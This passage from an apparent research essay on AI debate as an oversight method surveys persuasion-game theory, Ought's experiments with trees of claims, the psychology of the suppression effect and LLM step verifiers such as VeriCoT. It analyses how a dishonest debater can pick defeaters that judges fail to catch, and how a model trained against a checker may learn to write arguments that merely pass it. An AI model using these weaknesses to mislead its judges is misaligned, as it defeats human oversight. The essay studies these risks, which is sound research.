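The two ended up agreeing on a weaker argument for debate. Convincing objections to true claims may always exist, but may be harder to find than objections to false ones. If so, a system that tried a few clumsy lies during training would lose points and learn to be honest before it learned to lie well. This is a prediction about training and gives no guarantee about players skilled enough to find every objection. Demski said that spelling out the argument had somewhat reduced his confidence in debate.

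He also distinguished two standards for a claim. It meets the weaker one if no single honest reply would make the judge stop believing it, and the stronger one if it would survive the rest of the debate. He thought training was more likely to achieve the weaker standard, because a lie that one sentence can expose loses points on the next turn. One sentence about the crack would be enough, as long as the judge accepts the sensor's reading. A defeater that takes ten exchanges to establish gives Bob much less protection, because his incentive to begin depends on how all ten will go.

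### Persuasion games

Economists call similar contests persuasion games. Informed parties choose which verifiable facts to show a decision maker, and they can usually withhold facts but not invent them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant facts, and found that this depends on the decision maker. A sophisticated decision maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not enough in general, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

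As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, the condition for full disclosure is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the decision maker to know it. A debate with two opposing answers is designed to meet this condition. If the bridge is unsafe, Bob wants the judge to know, and if it is safe, Alice does.

A suspicious decision maker can learn the truth from a single party, without an opponent. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, describes the method as assuming the worst whenever someone may be withholding information. Suppose inspectors grade every bridge from 1 (worst) to 5, and Alice can show the certificate for one. If the judge treats a missing certificate as a grade of 1, Alice has a reason to show any better grade.

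The judge in this example knows that a certificate exists and what it would contain, but nobody can certify that Alice has left nothing out. As Mathis notes, an expert can hand over every document and still be unable to prove that there are no others. He says full disclosure fails in earlier models by the economist Hyun Song Shin because of this kind of gap in what can be proved. A judge who assumed the worst about every unmentioned fact would also never accept a defeasible argument, even when the bridge is sound.

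With two opposed parties, the judge can believe any claim that the other party doesn't refute, a more lenient rule that Mathis credits to Lipman and Seppi. Bob must have evidence that rules out any false claim Alice would gain from making, but Alice doesn't have to prove that her claim is true. Lipman and Seppi therefore say that surprisingly little needs to be provable. The judge needs to know only that the speakers' preferences conflict, and can be largely ignorant of their strategies.

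In a debate, the rule's effect depends heavily on what Alice has to claim. If Bob can challenge only her two premises, he has nothing to refute. If she also has to claim that the bridge is safe today, Bob can refute that with evidence of the crack, but not with evidence of a faulty gauge, because the bridge could still be safe. A judge who applied the rule strictly would then go on believing her. Bob can use the faulty gauge only if Alice has also asserted the link between her premises and her conclusion, for example by claiming that the inspection was accurate. A protocol that relies on refutation therefore has to make debaters state these links, so that undercutting defeaters have a claim to contradict.

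In these models, Bob also refutes Alice's claim conclusively if he shows a document that excludes it. The sensor's alarm is weaker evidence, because it supports "there is a crack" only defeasibly and Alice can dispute it. Once false counter-defeaters are possible, the judge again faces the problem that worried Demski and Shah. Persuasion games mostly avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can fake evidence.

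Models in which revealing a fact is free are also little help in predicting whether Bob will bother to reveal it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions, when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each sender discloses less if they expect others to disclose more. Adding another sender can then leave the decision maker worse off. If testing the weld is expensive, adding critics may therefore fail to expose a hidden defeater, because each critic may leave the test to the others.

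### Two arguments about five facts

It is harder to work out what opposed parties can do when there isn't time to reveal everything. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000) studies a case small enough to solve completely. Each of five relevant facts favours one of two debaters, and the listener wants to choose the debater favoured by the majority. Both debaters know all five facts. They can't lie, and each can raise only facts that favour their own side. The listener has time to hear only two facts.

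There are 32 ways the facts could fall. Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of them lead to the wrong decision when the debaters play as well as possible:

| Debate rule | Wrong decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater speaks, and wins by showing any two favourable facts | 10 |
| One debater speaks, and wins by showing two of facts 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5 | 4 |
| Both debaters show one fact at the same time (best possible rule) | 5 |
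| One debater shows a fact and the other answers with one (best possible rule) | 3 |

Adding an opponent therefore doesn't always improve the outcome. When both sides speak at once, the best rule does worse than a well-designed rule for a single speaker. The opponent helps only when able to reply, and even then removes only one of the four remaining errors.

The best rule for replies specifies which facts can answer each fact. Bob must answer fact 1 with fact 2, fact 2 with 3 or 5, fact 3 with 4, fact 4 with 2 or 5, and fact 5 with 1 or 4. Suppose facts 1 and 2 favour Alice and the other three favour Bob. If Alice raises fact 1, Bob loses despite having the majority, because the only acceptable answer is fact 2, which favours Alice. The opposite error occurs when facts 1, 3 and 5 favour Alice. She loses whichever one she raises, because Bob can answer fact 1 with fact 2 and either of the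 others with fact 4.

These errors happen even though both debaters are fully informed, nobody lies and the listener uses the best available rule. The opponent's reply can still fail because the truth depends on more facts than one reply can hold.

Glazer and Rubinstein mention in passing a change that removes every error. Alice names three facts that she says favour her, without proof, and Bob wins if and only if he shows that one of them favours him. If a majority of the facts favour Alice, she can name three that do, and Bob can't refute any of them. If not, at least one of any three she names must favour Bob, and he can prove it. The debate takes two moves and at most one piece of evidence. It works because Alice commits to a claim that is large enough to settle the question and that a single fact can refute if it is false.

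Kovařík and Carey also think that commitments of this kind are important to debate, although their feature debate leaves them out. They imagine two debaters who disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and a judge who can inspect only one pixel. One debater points to a brown patch and calls it the dog's ear. The other calls it a collar on a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts an earlier claim or says something specific enough for the judge to check with that one pixel.

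In the bridge case, Alice could likewise be made to claim that nothing has gone wrong since May. Bob could refute this with a single exception, such as the crack, and Alice would not have to list any. But the five-fact game has a closed list of facts, so Alice is right if Bob fails to refute her three. There is no closed list of what can go wrong with a bridge, so if Bob fails to refute her claim, she may be right or he may not have looked inside the weld.

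A small survey by Glazer and Rubinstein of students at Tel Aviv University also addresses how much a judge should read into Bob's silence. They asked 38 students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most of the world's capitals. In the scenario, an opponent has just shown that education got worse in Bangkok, and the student has time to mention an improvement in only one of Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half the students chose Manila. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78 per cent of a second group of 62 chose Brussels. Another group of 58 had to answer a report about Tuesday's television programmes with one about either Wednesday's or Thursday's, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday.

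Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that the preference for a nearby city may be reasonable, even though the facts about each city are equally informative. If Bob answers Bangkok with Cairo, listeners infer that Manila would not have helped him. A judge who sees the sentence Bob is answering can therefore learn more from his reply than a judge who sees the reply in isolation. But the first judge can still be misled if Bob skipped Manila only because he didn't know the facts about it.

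### How often a defeater would get through

Some invented figures show how quickly small failures add up. Suppose an argument has 20 steps and each has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden defeater, independently of the others. The probability that at least one step has a defeater is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33,

so a third of such arguments contain one. Now suppose opponents find 90 per cent of the defeaters and judges recognise 80 per cent of those. Debate then corrects 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent, and misses 28 per cent. The chance that a given step has an uncorrected defeater is 0.02 × 0.28, or 0.0056, and for the whole argument it is

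1 − 0.9944²⁰ ≈ 0.11.

About 11 per cent of arguments contain an uncorrected defeater. In some of these, the opponent exposed a different defeater. If exposing one is enough to defeat the whole argument, about 8 per cent of all arguments contain a defeater but face no successful objection.

Debate has removed about two-thirds of the flawed arguments in this example, or three-quarters on the more generous count. That may be well worth having for a short argument about an ordinary decision. But at the same rates, 43 per cent of 100-step arguments contain an uncorrected defeater. To bring the figure for 20-step arguments down to 1 per cent, opponents and judges together would have to catch 97.5 per cent of defeaters instead of 72 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the rules always let Bob speak and that Alice never talks the judge out of a true objection. If either assumption fails,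 more arguments will contain uncorrected defeaters.

The discussion so far assumes that defeaters occur by chance in arguments made in good faith. A dishonest debater defending a wrong answer needs a flawed argument. If all of her premises are true and her deductions are valid, at least one of her steps must have a defeater, so the 2 per cent rate no longer applies. If she includes exactly one and debate catches it 72 per cent of the time, she wins 28 per cent of her debates.

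She can also choose which defeater to rely on. An average catch rate of 72 per cent could mean that debate has a 72 per cent chance of catching any given defeater, in which case choosing doesn't help her. But it could also mean that debate always catches 72 per cent of defeaters and never catches the rest, perhaps because they take too long to explain. Suppose she can think of ten arguments for her answer, each with one defeater drawn at random from this mixture, and can tell which ones Bob would fail to expose. The chance that at least one of the ten is safe for her is

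1 − 0.72¹⁰ ≈ 0.96.

The same average is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 28 per cent in one case and 96 per cent in the other. Real defeaters probably fall between these extremes. A crack that sets off an alarm is easier to report than a pattern of small omissions across a long inspection history. A debater trained to win will learn which kind of defeater helps it win.

Demski recognises the same difficulty in his own break-even calculation, which treats all lies as equally hard to tell. He says it becomes a general argument for honesty only if one believes that the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. A designer who wants to infer soundness from a catch rate likewise has to measure that rate on defeaters picked by a debater who is trying to win.

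## Experiments with people judging single steps

The figures of 2, 90 and 80 per cent in that calculation don't come from an experiment. To measure them, an experimenter would have to show people single steps, some with a hidden defeater, and count how many they approve. Ought's 2020 experiment with film reviews comes closest. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied a simpler situation, in which people judge a short inference. There are no debaters, and there is usually no fact about whether the conclusion is true.

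### Ought's trees of claims

In each trial, an expert read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent confident that the claim was true or that it was false, and this judgement served as the right answer. The expert then built a tree of evidence for the claim, even if it was false. In the deepest trees, several subclaims supported the main claim, and quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine every step using only further quotations.

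Each judge saw one step. Judges of the top step saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Judges of a lower step saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was.

At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a chosen percentile. For example, if four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. A step passed if this figure was above a chosen threshold. Ought then applied a weakest-link rule, under which the main claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed.

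The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Of the judgements, 1,552 concerned the 207 steps of the two-level trees, 344 concerned a simpler version in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and 826 concerned the bare claims without any argument. For the bare claims, judges' median estimate was 50 per cent whether the claim was true or false. When they had to choose between true and false, they got only 20 of the original 51 claims right, so any success with the trees came from the arguments.

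### How much the result depends on the threshold

Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. Recall is the share of true claims that the method accepts, and accuracy is the share of all claims that it classifies correctly. For the two-level trees, these figures vary a great deal with the percentile and the threshold:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
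|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The first row shows the best result. The method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The 1st percentile of a handful of estimates is practically the lowest one, and each tree received about 32 estimates. A single very sceptical judge on a single step could therefore cause a whole tree to be rejected, which explains why the method accepted so few false claims and rejected so many true ones.

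A rule that accepted 11 of the 49 trees at random would get at least ten true ones less than once in 500 tries, so the judges could probably tell true claims from false ones to some degree. But Ought chose the percentile and threshold after seeing the data, by looking for the highest recall with a precision above 80 per cent. Searching many settings makes it more likely that one will do well by chance, and Ought warns that good settings were sparse. Under the third row's setting, the method classified 29 claims correctly, while rejecting every claim would have got 25 right.

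The experiment also does not show whether splitting an argument further helps, which is an important question for recursive debate. With its own best setting, the one-level version reached a precision of 0.82, a recall of 0.36 and an accuracy of 0.65. Ought says its results do not establish whether the one-level and two-level versions differ significantly. Some judges of the two-level trees also saw more text, which may have given those trees an advantage.

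Individual judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to accept steps, with average estimates above 50 per cent for most of them, even where the experts thought the claim false. The weakest-link rule does little to correct for this tendency because it doesn't combine the doubts about separate steps. At a threshold of 50 per cent, a four-step tree passes if each step scores 60 per cent, although the chance that all four hold is only about 13 per cent if the steps are independent.

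### The false claims that passed

To see what had gone wrong, Ought examined the errors under the setting in the third row. It lists nine false claims that the method accepted, out of 25. (A precision of 0.60 implies eight, so there is a small inconsistency in the published figures.) Ought then gave each error one or more causes:

- In eight cases, judges overlooked that part of the claim had no evidence behind it.
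- In eight cases, a single step was too complex.
- In three cases, the evidence was ambiguous or figurative.
- In three cases, the claim was not clearly false after all.
- In two cases, the rebuttals were poorly chosen.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. They omit that the reviewer was glad to see the film's artistic treatment of history spread, rather than its political statement.

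The judge made a mistake about the step as written, because a careful judge could have noticed the gap between "the film is spreading" and "its political statement is spreading" without any further information. The second expert could not point out this gap by quoting, since reviews don't contain sentences stating that a subclaim fails to support a claim, but could have explained it in one line in their own words. There was also a hidden defeater, the reviewer's actual reason for being pleased, which was in the review but which the judge didn't see.

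The case of the "high-school activists" is closer to a pure hidden defeater. The quotations called them "kids" and "brats", but the full review showed that they were adults. The judge in such a case may have weighed the evidence well. Even a more careful judge who saw only the quotations would have leaned towards the wrong answer.

The opponent struggled partly because the rules limited rebuttals to 200 characters of quotation. According to Ought, perhaps 300 characters would have been enough for some claims of this kind, while others needed context from throughout a review of about 5,000 characters. If Ought had let the opponent write "the reviewer is calling these adults immature" and cite three scattered phrases, the judge would at least have had a reason to doubt the quotations.

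It is hard to say how many of the nine errors were due to hidden defeaters. Ought says that many claims had the same structure as the one about the activists, but it lists ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause of only three errors. Those three also had other causes, a claim that was not clearly false in two of them and poorly chosen rebuttals in the third. On the other hand, the error in the China example was listed under "missing evidence" but also involved a fact the judge never saw. The nine cases show that hidden defeaters occur when people judge ordinary arguments one step at a time, but the cases are too few and their causes too mixed to estimate how often.

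The experiments also can't separate the harm from isolation from the harm caused by restricting replies to quotations. Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims, with supporting quotations and rebuttals of their own, but had not tested this when it published. This would make the experiment more like debate and could remove the difficulty with the China claim. It would help less where a judge needs to know the tone of a whole review, because the judge would have to trust the opponent's summary of it.

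### True claims that failed

Under the same setting, the method rejected 12 of the 24 true claims. The experts' mistakes in building the trees contributed substantially to eight of these errors. Indirect or ambiguous evidence that was hard to fit into a small tree contributed to six of the 12.

Ought gives the example of a film review that describes a decent woman's bad days at length: a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver blowing exhaust fumes in traffic, a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the film is good, but no single sentence does. An honest debater who wants to use short quotations to prove that the film is good has the same problem as an opponent who wants to show that "kids" means adults. Short quotations can therefore damage completeness as well as soundness.

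Ought's experts also did not try to win the way a trained debater would. The same expert wrote each claim and built its tree, under instructions to choose claims that two-level trees would support best. These experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. Ought adds that untrained experts may be worse at arguing for false claims than for true ones. If so, a system practised in arguing for false claims could do better against the same judges.

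### One added sentence in the suppression task

Ought's judges tended to accept what they saw. Psychologists have found the same tendency with much simpler material and have tested what changes people's minds. The best-known experiment is Ruth Byrne's, in *Suppressing valid inferences with conditionals* (1989).

Byrne's participants read that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Almost all of them agreed that she would study late. This form of argument, from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", is called modus ponens, and in standard logic it is valid whatever else is true. But when Byrne added the sentence "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 per cent of participants agreed.

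The added sentence only raises the possibility that the library is closed. Psychologists call the drop in agreement the suppression effect. Their term for a condition that can prevent the usual result, such as a closed library, is a disabling condition, or *disabler*. A disabler that is actually present is a defeater of the inference.

The effect depends on what the added premise suggests, since making the argument longer is not enough to produce it. In *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, Cariani and Rips use the premise that if it was raining, Alicia got wet. Adding that she got wet if she forgot her umbrella lowers agreement with the conclusion that she got wet, because it suggests that an umbrella would have kept her dry. Adding that she got wet if she fell into the pond makes almost no difference, because it gives another way to get wet without suggesting how she could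 have stayed dry in the rain.

Later studies have replicated the effect, although Byrne's result was relatively strong. Cariani and Rips compiled results from six publications in which participants had to say what follows from the premises. The median acceptance rate for modus ponens was about half after a sentence of the umbrella kind. In a review they cite, acceptance of the plain argument ranged from 89 to 100 per cent across studies. One of the six publications, *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* by Byrne and colleagues (1999), reports four further experiments. In *How knowledge interferes with reasoning*, Neth and Beller (1999) replicated the effect with materials they had validated separately before using them in a reasoning task.

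Cariani and Rips ran two small experiments, with 31 students in the first and 16 in the second, to address the possibility that participants ignore the instructions and say how confident they would be in everyday life. They told the students to accept a conclusion only if it must be true whenever the statements above it are true, and report that suppression still occurred.

Psychologists disagree about how to interpret the effect. Some take it as evidence that human reasoning is non-monotonic. Cariani and Rips argue that the logic stays the same and the meaning of the premise shifts. On their account, "if it was raining, Alicia got wet" is a claim about every situation under consideration in which it rained. At first a listener leaves out situations in which she has an umbrella. Once somebody mentions umbrellas, the listener includes those situations and no longer accepts the premise in its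 wider sense.

Both explanations have the same practical result for a debate. A judge's approval of a step depends on which possibilities the judge has in mind, and a sentence elsewhere in the argument can change those possibilities. On the second explanation, a judge who sees only the step and a judge who has read more of the argument are assessing different claims expressed in the same words.

The experiments offer some encouragement about the opponent's role. One short sentence made about half of the participants withdraw an inference that nearly everyone accepted without it, so Bob may need only to say "unless there is a crack". The participants who kept the inference were not necessarily wrong, since the instructions told many of them to judge by logic and the added sentence left the library's opening hours unknown. The result therefore can't be used in place of the 80 per cent of exposed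 defeaters that judges were supposed to recognise. Measuring that share would require an experiment in which a disabler is actually present.

A dishonest debater can also use this effect. If mentioning a possible closure makes people doubt a good inference, Bob can cast doubt on a sound bridge by saying it would be unsafe if its gauge had been faulty, even though the gauge was fine. Alice then has to use a turn to discuss the gauge. How well this works probably depends on the disabler. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, found that acceptance was affected by the disabler's salience, meaning how important people thought it was for the result. A judge who doesn't know the subject has little basis for judging that importance.

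### Exceptions that people think of for themselves

In Byrne's task, the experimenter mentions the disabler, but someone judging a step in isolation often has to think of it unaided. The psychologist Denise Cummins and her colleagues studied this situation in *Conditional reasoning and causation* (1991). They asked people to judge the conclusions of short arguments based on rules about causes and effects. Some rules had many disablers and others few, but the arguments mentioned none. People were less willing to accept modus ponens when the rule had many disablers.

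"If someone turns on the air conditioner, she feels cool" has several obvious disablers, such as a broken machine, an open window, or a fever. People who read the rule seem to recall some of these and grow less sure that she feels cool. In later experiments, Cummins found that such knowledge influenced judgements more than the argument's logical form did. She also varied how familiar the causal relationship was, and people were less willing to accept conclusions about relationships they knew well.

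Wim De Neys and colleagues at the University of Leuven tested the role of recall more directly. They asked 40 students to rate conclusions from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "can't tell" and 7 meant very sure that the conclusion followed. The students then listed disablers for eight rules, with about half a minute for each. The 12 students who listed the most gave modus ponens an average rating of 5.44, compared with 6.29 for the ten who listed the fewest. People who were better at thinking of exceptions were more cautious, but on average they still leaned towards accepting the conclusion.

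That comparison is between different people, who may differ in other ways. In another experiment, the Leuven group compared each person with themselves. Nineteen students were given a set of rules and had a minute and a half per rule to list as many disablers as they could. About a month later, without being reminded of their lists, they rated conclusions based on the same rules. Acceptance of modus ponens fell steadily with the number of disablers a student had named for the rule. Ratings fell gradually for 12 of the 19 students, and none of the 19 showed a single sharp drop.

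The group also ran a class experiment in which it supplied the disablers. The 86 students saw rules accompanied by zero to four disablers, and each additional one lowered acceptance. The researchers concluded that people keep searching for exceptions after finding one, and that each exception affects their judgment.

Geiger and Oberauer (2007), in *Reasoning with conditionals*, dispute the second part of this conclusion. Rules with many kinds of disabler may also fail more often, and the earlier experiments did not separate the number of kinds from the frequency of exceptions. Geiger and Oberauer gave people information about both, using invented rules that nobody had prior knowledge of. The frequency of exceptions had a strong effect, while the number of kinds did not account for people's judgements. Fernbach and Darlow (2010), in *Causal Conditional Reasoning and Conditional Likelihood*,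 likewise propose that people estimate how likely the effect is given the cause, which depends on more than the number of disablers.

This dispute affects how a judge should treat a long list of objections. If people count exceptions, a debater can weaken a good step by naming five far-fetched ones. If people instead estimate how often exceptions occur, those five should do little damage, as long as the judge knows they are rare. A judge who knows the subject would then be better protected against both kinds of dishonesty, because people learn frequencies from experience.

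Recalling counterexamples also takes effort. *Working memory and counterexample retrieval for causal conditionals* (2005) reports that people with a larger working memory came up with more counterexamples in a limited time. In the Leuven group's timing data, people took about three-quarters of a second longer over modus ponens when a rule had many disablers, which fits the idea that they were searching for disablers. Someone who must judge many steps quickly may cut that search short.

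Neth and Johnson-Laird (1999), in *The search for counterexamples in human reasoning*, watched a small group of participants work through inferences about sets, often by drawing diagrams. When participants called an inference invalid, they were right 62 times out of 69. But when they looked for a counterexample and found none, they frequently concluded from this that the inference was valid. A thorough search can justify that conclusion when the problem involves a few sets, but someone reasoning about a bridge may not know what to look for.

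### A judge outside their own field

The psychological results suggest that people are worse at noticing defeaters outside their own field. This matters for debate, which is most useful when the judge knows less than the debaters. People accept simple inferences almost automatically unless an exception comes to mind, they draw on what they know to think of exceptions, and they are more willing to accept conclusions about unfamiliar causes. When a step relies on a bridge having passed inspection in May, a bridge engineer may think of fatigue, floods and badly calibrated gauges, while a film critic may think of no exceptions and approve the step with more confidence than the engineer.

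Applying these results to debate requires inference, because none of the experiments compared specialists with outsiders judging the same argument. Most participants were students reasoning about everyday matters, such as air conditioners and libraries, in arguments of two or three sentences. Nobody was trying to deceive them, and they had nothing to gain from being right. In the Leuven experiments, participants could also choose their own standard for accepting a conclusion.

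The results also measure people's willingness to accept a conclusion, not their accuracy. Suppose that 95 per cent of the bridges that pass are safe. The engineer who thinks of ten rare faults and refuses to approve any bridge will be wrong more often than the critic who approves them all. Knowledge improves judges' verdicts only if it helps them tell which exceptions are likely in a given case, or which questions to ask. Geiger and Oberauer's emphasis on frequency gives some reason to expect this of experts, but isn't a test of it.

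Outsiders might also compensate by being suspicious in general. A critic who knows nothing about bridges can still reason that there must be ways for a bridge to fail after an inspection. Cummins's result about familiarity suggests that people don't usually do this unprompted, although instructions could encourage it. Ought's most accurate setting had a similar effect, since one sceptical judge could reject a tree. Its low recall suggests that when judges can't tell which steps deserve suspicion, they reject good trees too.

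People may judge even mathematical steps by the examples they can think of, although proved mathematical rules have no exceptions. *Knowledge of Examples Affects Conditional Reasoning with Mathematical Content* (2025) extends this research to statements such as "the sum of two even numbers is even". A judge with no training in a branch of mathematics could therefore misjudge a purely deductive step. In that case, the mistake would come from the checking rather than from a missing fact.

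If the inference is right, outsiders need Bob, the opponent, to mention the crack because they are less likely to ask about it. They also need to know enough to see that a crack matters more than a scratch in the paint. The suppression experiments show that a mention often changes people's minds about a library, where everyone understands why opening hours matter. They don't show whether it works as well for a sensor reading that the judge has never heard of. An experiment could test this by giving engineers and non-engineers the same steps, with and without Bob's objection, for bridges whose true condition the experimenter knows.

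## Experiments with language models checking single steps

The judge of a debate step can also be a language model, and it can fail to account for the crack in the bridge in two ways. It may approve the step even after Bob reports the crack, or it may not consider that there could be a crack if nobody mentions one. Recognising a reported defeater is a separate ability from suspecting an unmentioned one, and a model could have the first without the second.

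Recognition is easy to test by adding the defeater and seeing whether the verdict changes. Suspicion is harder to test, because bridges with the same inspection record can be sound or cracked. A judge with this ability would be as confident that a bridge is safe as the share of similar bridges that turn out to be safe warrants, and could name the faults worth checking. The Leuven psychologists measured something close to naming faults when they had students list disablers. Much of the research on models that check reasoning tests neither recognition nor suspicion, because the steps it uses are deductions.

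### Showing the checker only the cited premises

In 2023, researchers isolated steps partly because language models were bad at checking long arguments. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo complete chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), with 50 valid and 50 flawed chains for each of six kinds of problem. The model approved 97 per cent of the valid chains but caught only 7 per cent of the flawed ones. Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant premises distracted it.

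In a format called Natural Program, the model solving a problem first numbers the facts in the question. It then labels each step with its own number and those of the statements it relies on, as in "#5 (by #1)". To check a step, the verifier sees only that step, the statements it cites and a worked example of a check. A chain passes if all its steps pass. This is safe for deductions because they are monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from the cited statements still follows when other statements are added.

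To find out how much the narrower context helped, Ling and colleagues ran the same stepwise check with all the earlier statements left in:

| Problems | Accuracy with all statements | Accuracy with cited statements only |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 60% | 84% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice maths) | 61% | 67% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 57% | 73% |
| AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 60% | 68% |
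| Dates | 51% | 73% |
| Last letters of words | 51% | 51% |
| Average | 57% | 69% |

About three-quarters of the average gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of valid chains that the verifier approved rose from 66 to 85 per cent, while the share of flawed chains it caught rose only from 48 to 54 per cent. On the date problems, the share of flawed chains it caught fell from 76 to 56 per cent. Narrowing the context therefore improved completeness more than soundness. GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

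Four of the six sets are mathematics, and the other two have definite procedures for finding the answer. A missing premise is usually easy to notice in such problems. In one example, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, and the verifier rejected the step because 0.46 doesn't follow from that fact alone. But if Alice cites the pass in May and leaves out the sensor alarm, her step still looks complete, because the alarm was never one of its premises.

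Even in this setting, isolation could hide a fault. In one problem, Melanie has ten quarters and 17 pennies, her parents give her more pennies, and the solver must find how many pennies she has now. The solving model converted the quarters into 250 pennies and began with 267. Given the statement the step cites, that is a reasonable way to count money in pennies. But "pennies" in the question means coins, so, as with the iceberg, a word has one meaning in the step and another elsewhere. The verifier didn't catch the misreading.

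Natural Program also lets the solver determine what the verifier sees. In premise-augmented reasoning chains (PARC), a method from 2025, a model instead reads everything before each step of a finished chain and picks out the premises the step depends on, which turns the chain into a graph. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) uses PARC in a tool for inspecting model reasoning and cites a recall of 90 per cent, meaning that PARC finds nine in ten of the premises. The paper also says that PARC cannot handle steps that need common sense or specialist knowledge.

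In a debate, a method like this would choose the premises instead of Alice. But even with perfect recall, it would miss the crack, because it searches for statements that support the conclusion. A protocol for defeasible steps would also need to search the rest of the argument for statements that count against the conclusion.

### Supplying the missing premises

Outside mathematics, few steps follow from what the reasoner has written down. *VeriCoT* tries to fill the gaps and then check the result as a deduction. As Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe it, the program keeps a growing set of established statements, which is empty at first. For each step of a chain of thought:

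1. A language model translates the step into a formula of first-order logic.
2. A solver, a program that tests what follows from a set of formulas, checks whether the established statements contradict the step. If they do, VeriCoT records a contradiction and moves on.
3. If not, the solver checks whether the established statements already entail the step. If they do, the step joins them.
4. Otherwise, a language model looks for premises that would support the step, in the question, the source document or common sense. The solver discards any that contradict the established statements.
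5. If the remaining premises close the gap, they and the step join the established statements. If not, VeriCoT records the step as ungrounded.

In Feng and colleagues' example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The second step is that Charlie is at most 18 that year. Nothing so far connects birth years to ages, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Later it adds a rule from the source document that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. It then follows deductively from these premises that Charlie qualifies.

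The consistency test in line 4 can't detect a defeater that nobody has stated. If F is the set of established statements and P a proposed premise, the solver discards P only when F entails ¬P, so a fact outside F has no effect. In the bridge example, F includes the statement that the bridge passed in May, and P might be "every bridge that passed is safe". Nothing in F contradicts P, so VeriCoT adds P and then correctly proves that the bridge is safe, whether or not there is a crack.

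The test does better when the chain has already mentioned the defeater. If earlier steps established that the alarm means a crack and that cracked bridges are unsafe, "the bridge is safe" contradicts them and VeriCoT reports it. If those steps come later, the chain still fails, but VeriCoT flags the true statement that cracked bridges are unsafe as the error, because F already contains the false rule about inspections.

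An undercutting defeater can go undetected even when the chain states it. "The gauge was faulty" is consistent with "every bridge that passed is safe", so both can belong to F. Reiter's default rule had the same weakness when its only justification was that the bridge is safe. VeriCoT's added premises are stronger than a default, however, because they replace "normally" with "every". Once P is in F, no later information makes the program withdraw it.

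An optional last check might catch some of these cases. A second language model judges whether each premise attributed to the source document appears there, and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. Suppose another page of the benefits document excludes married children, and Charlie is married. The rule about children under 21 is still in the document, so a model that checks only whether the rule appears there should approve it. The common-sense check gives the model more room to object, because it could point out that bridges sometimes crack after an inspection.

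Across three sets of problems, the judging model accepted between 84 and 93 per cent of the common-sense premises. Those figures don't reveal how many of the accepted premises had exceptions that mattered. The main results, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, give some indirect evidence:

| Problems | Chains that pass without added premises | Chains that pass with them | Correct answers among passing chains | Correct answers overall |
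|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| SARA (tax law) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |

Almost no chain passed without added premises, which suggests that ordinary written reasoning is rarely deductive as it stands. Passing was most informative for ProofWriter, where the facts and rules in the problem settle the answer. For the biomedical questions, chains that passed were only about three percentage points more likely to be correct than chains in general. About 16 per cent of the biomedical chains that passed led to a wrong answer, even though every translated step followed from the premises. In those cases a premise or a translation was presumably wrong, and some of the premises may have been generalisations with a relevant exception.

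Feng and colleagues also let the model revise its reasoning after reading VeriCoT's error reports. The share of ProofWriter chains that passed rose from 45 to 60 per cent, but the share of passing chains that had correct answers fell from 94 to 90 per cent. That second share fell less on the tax problems and rose slightly on the biomedical questions. A debater trained against such a checker would have a stronger incentive to write arguments that pass. But an honest opponent gains a stated claim to attack, as with the premise that nothing is abnormal.

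### Checking each step as the model writes it

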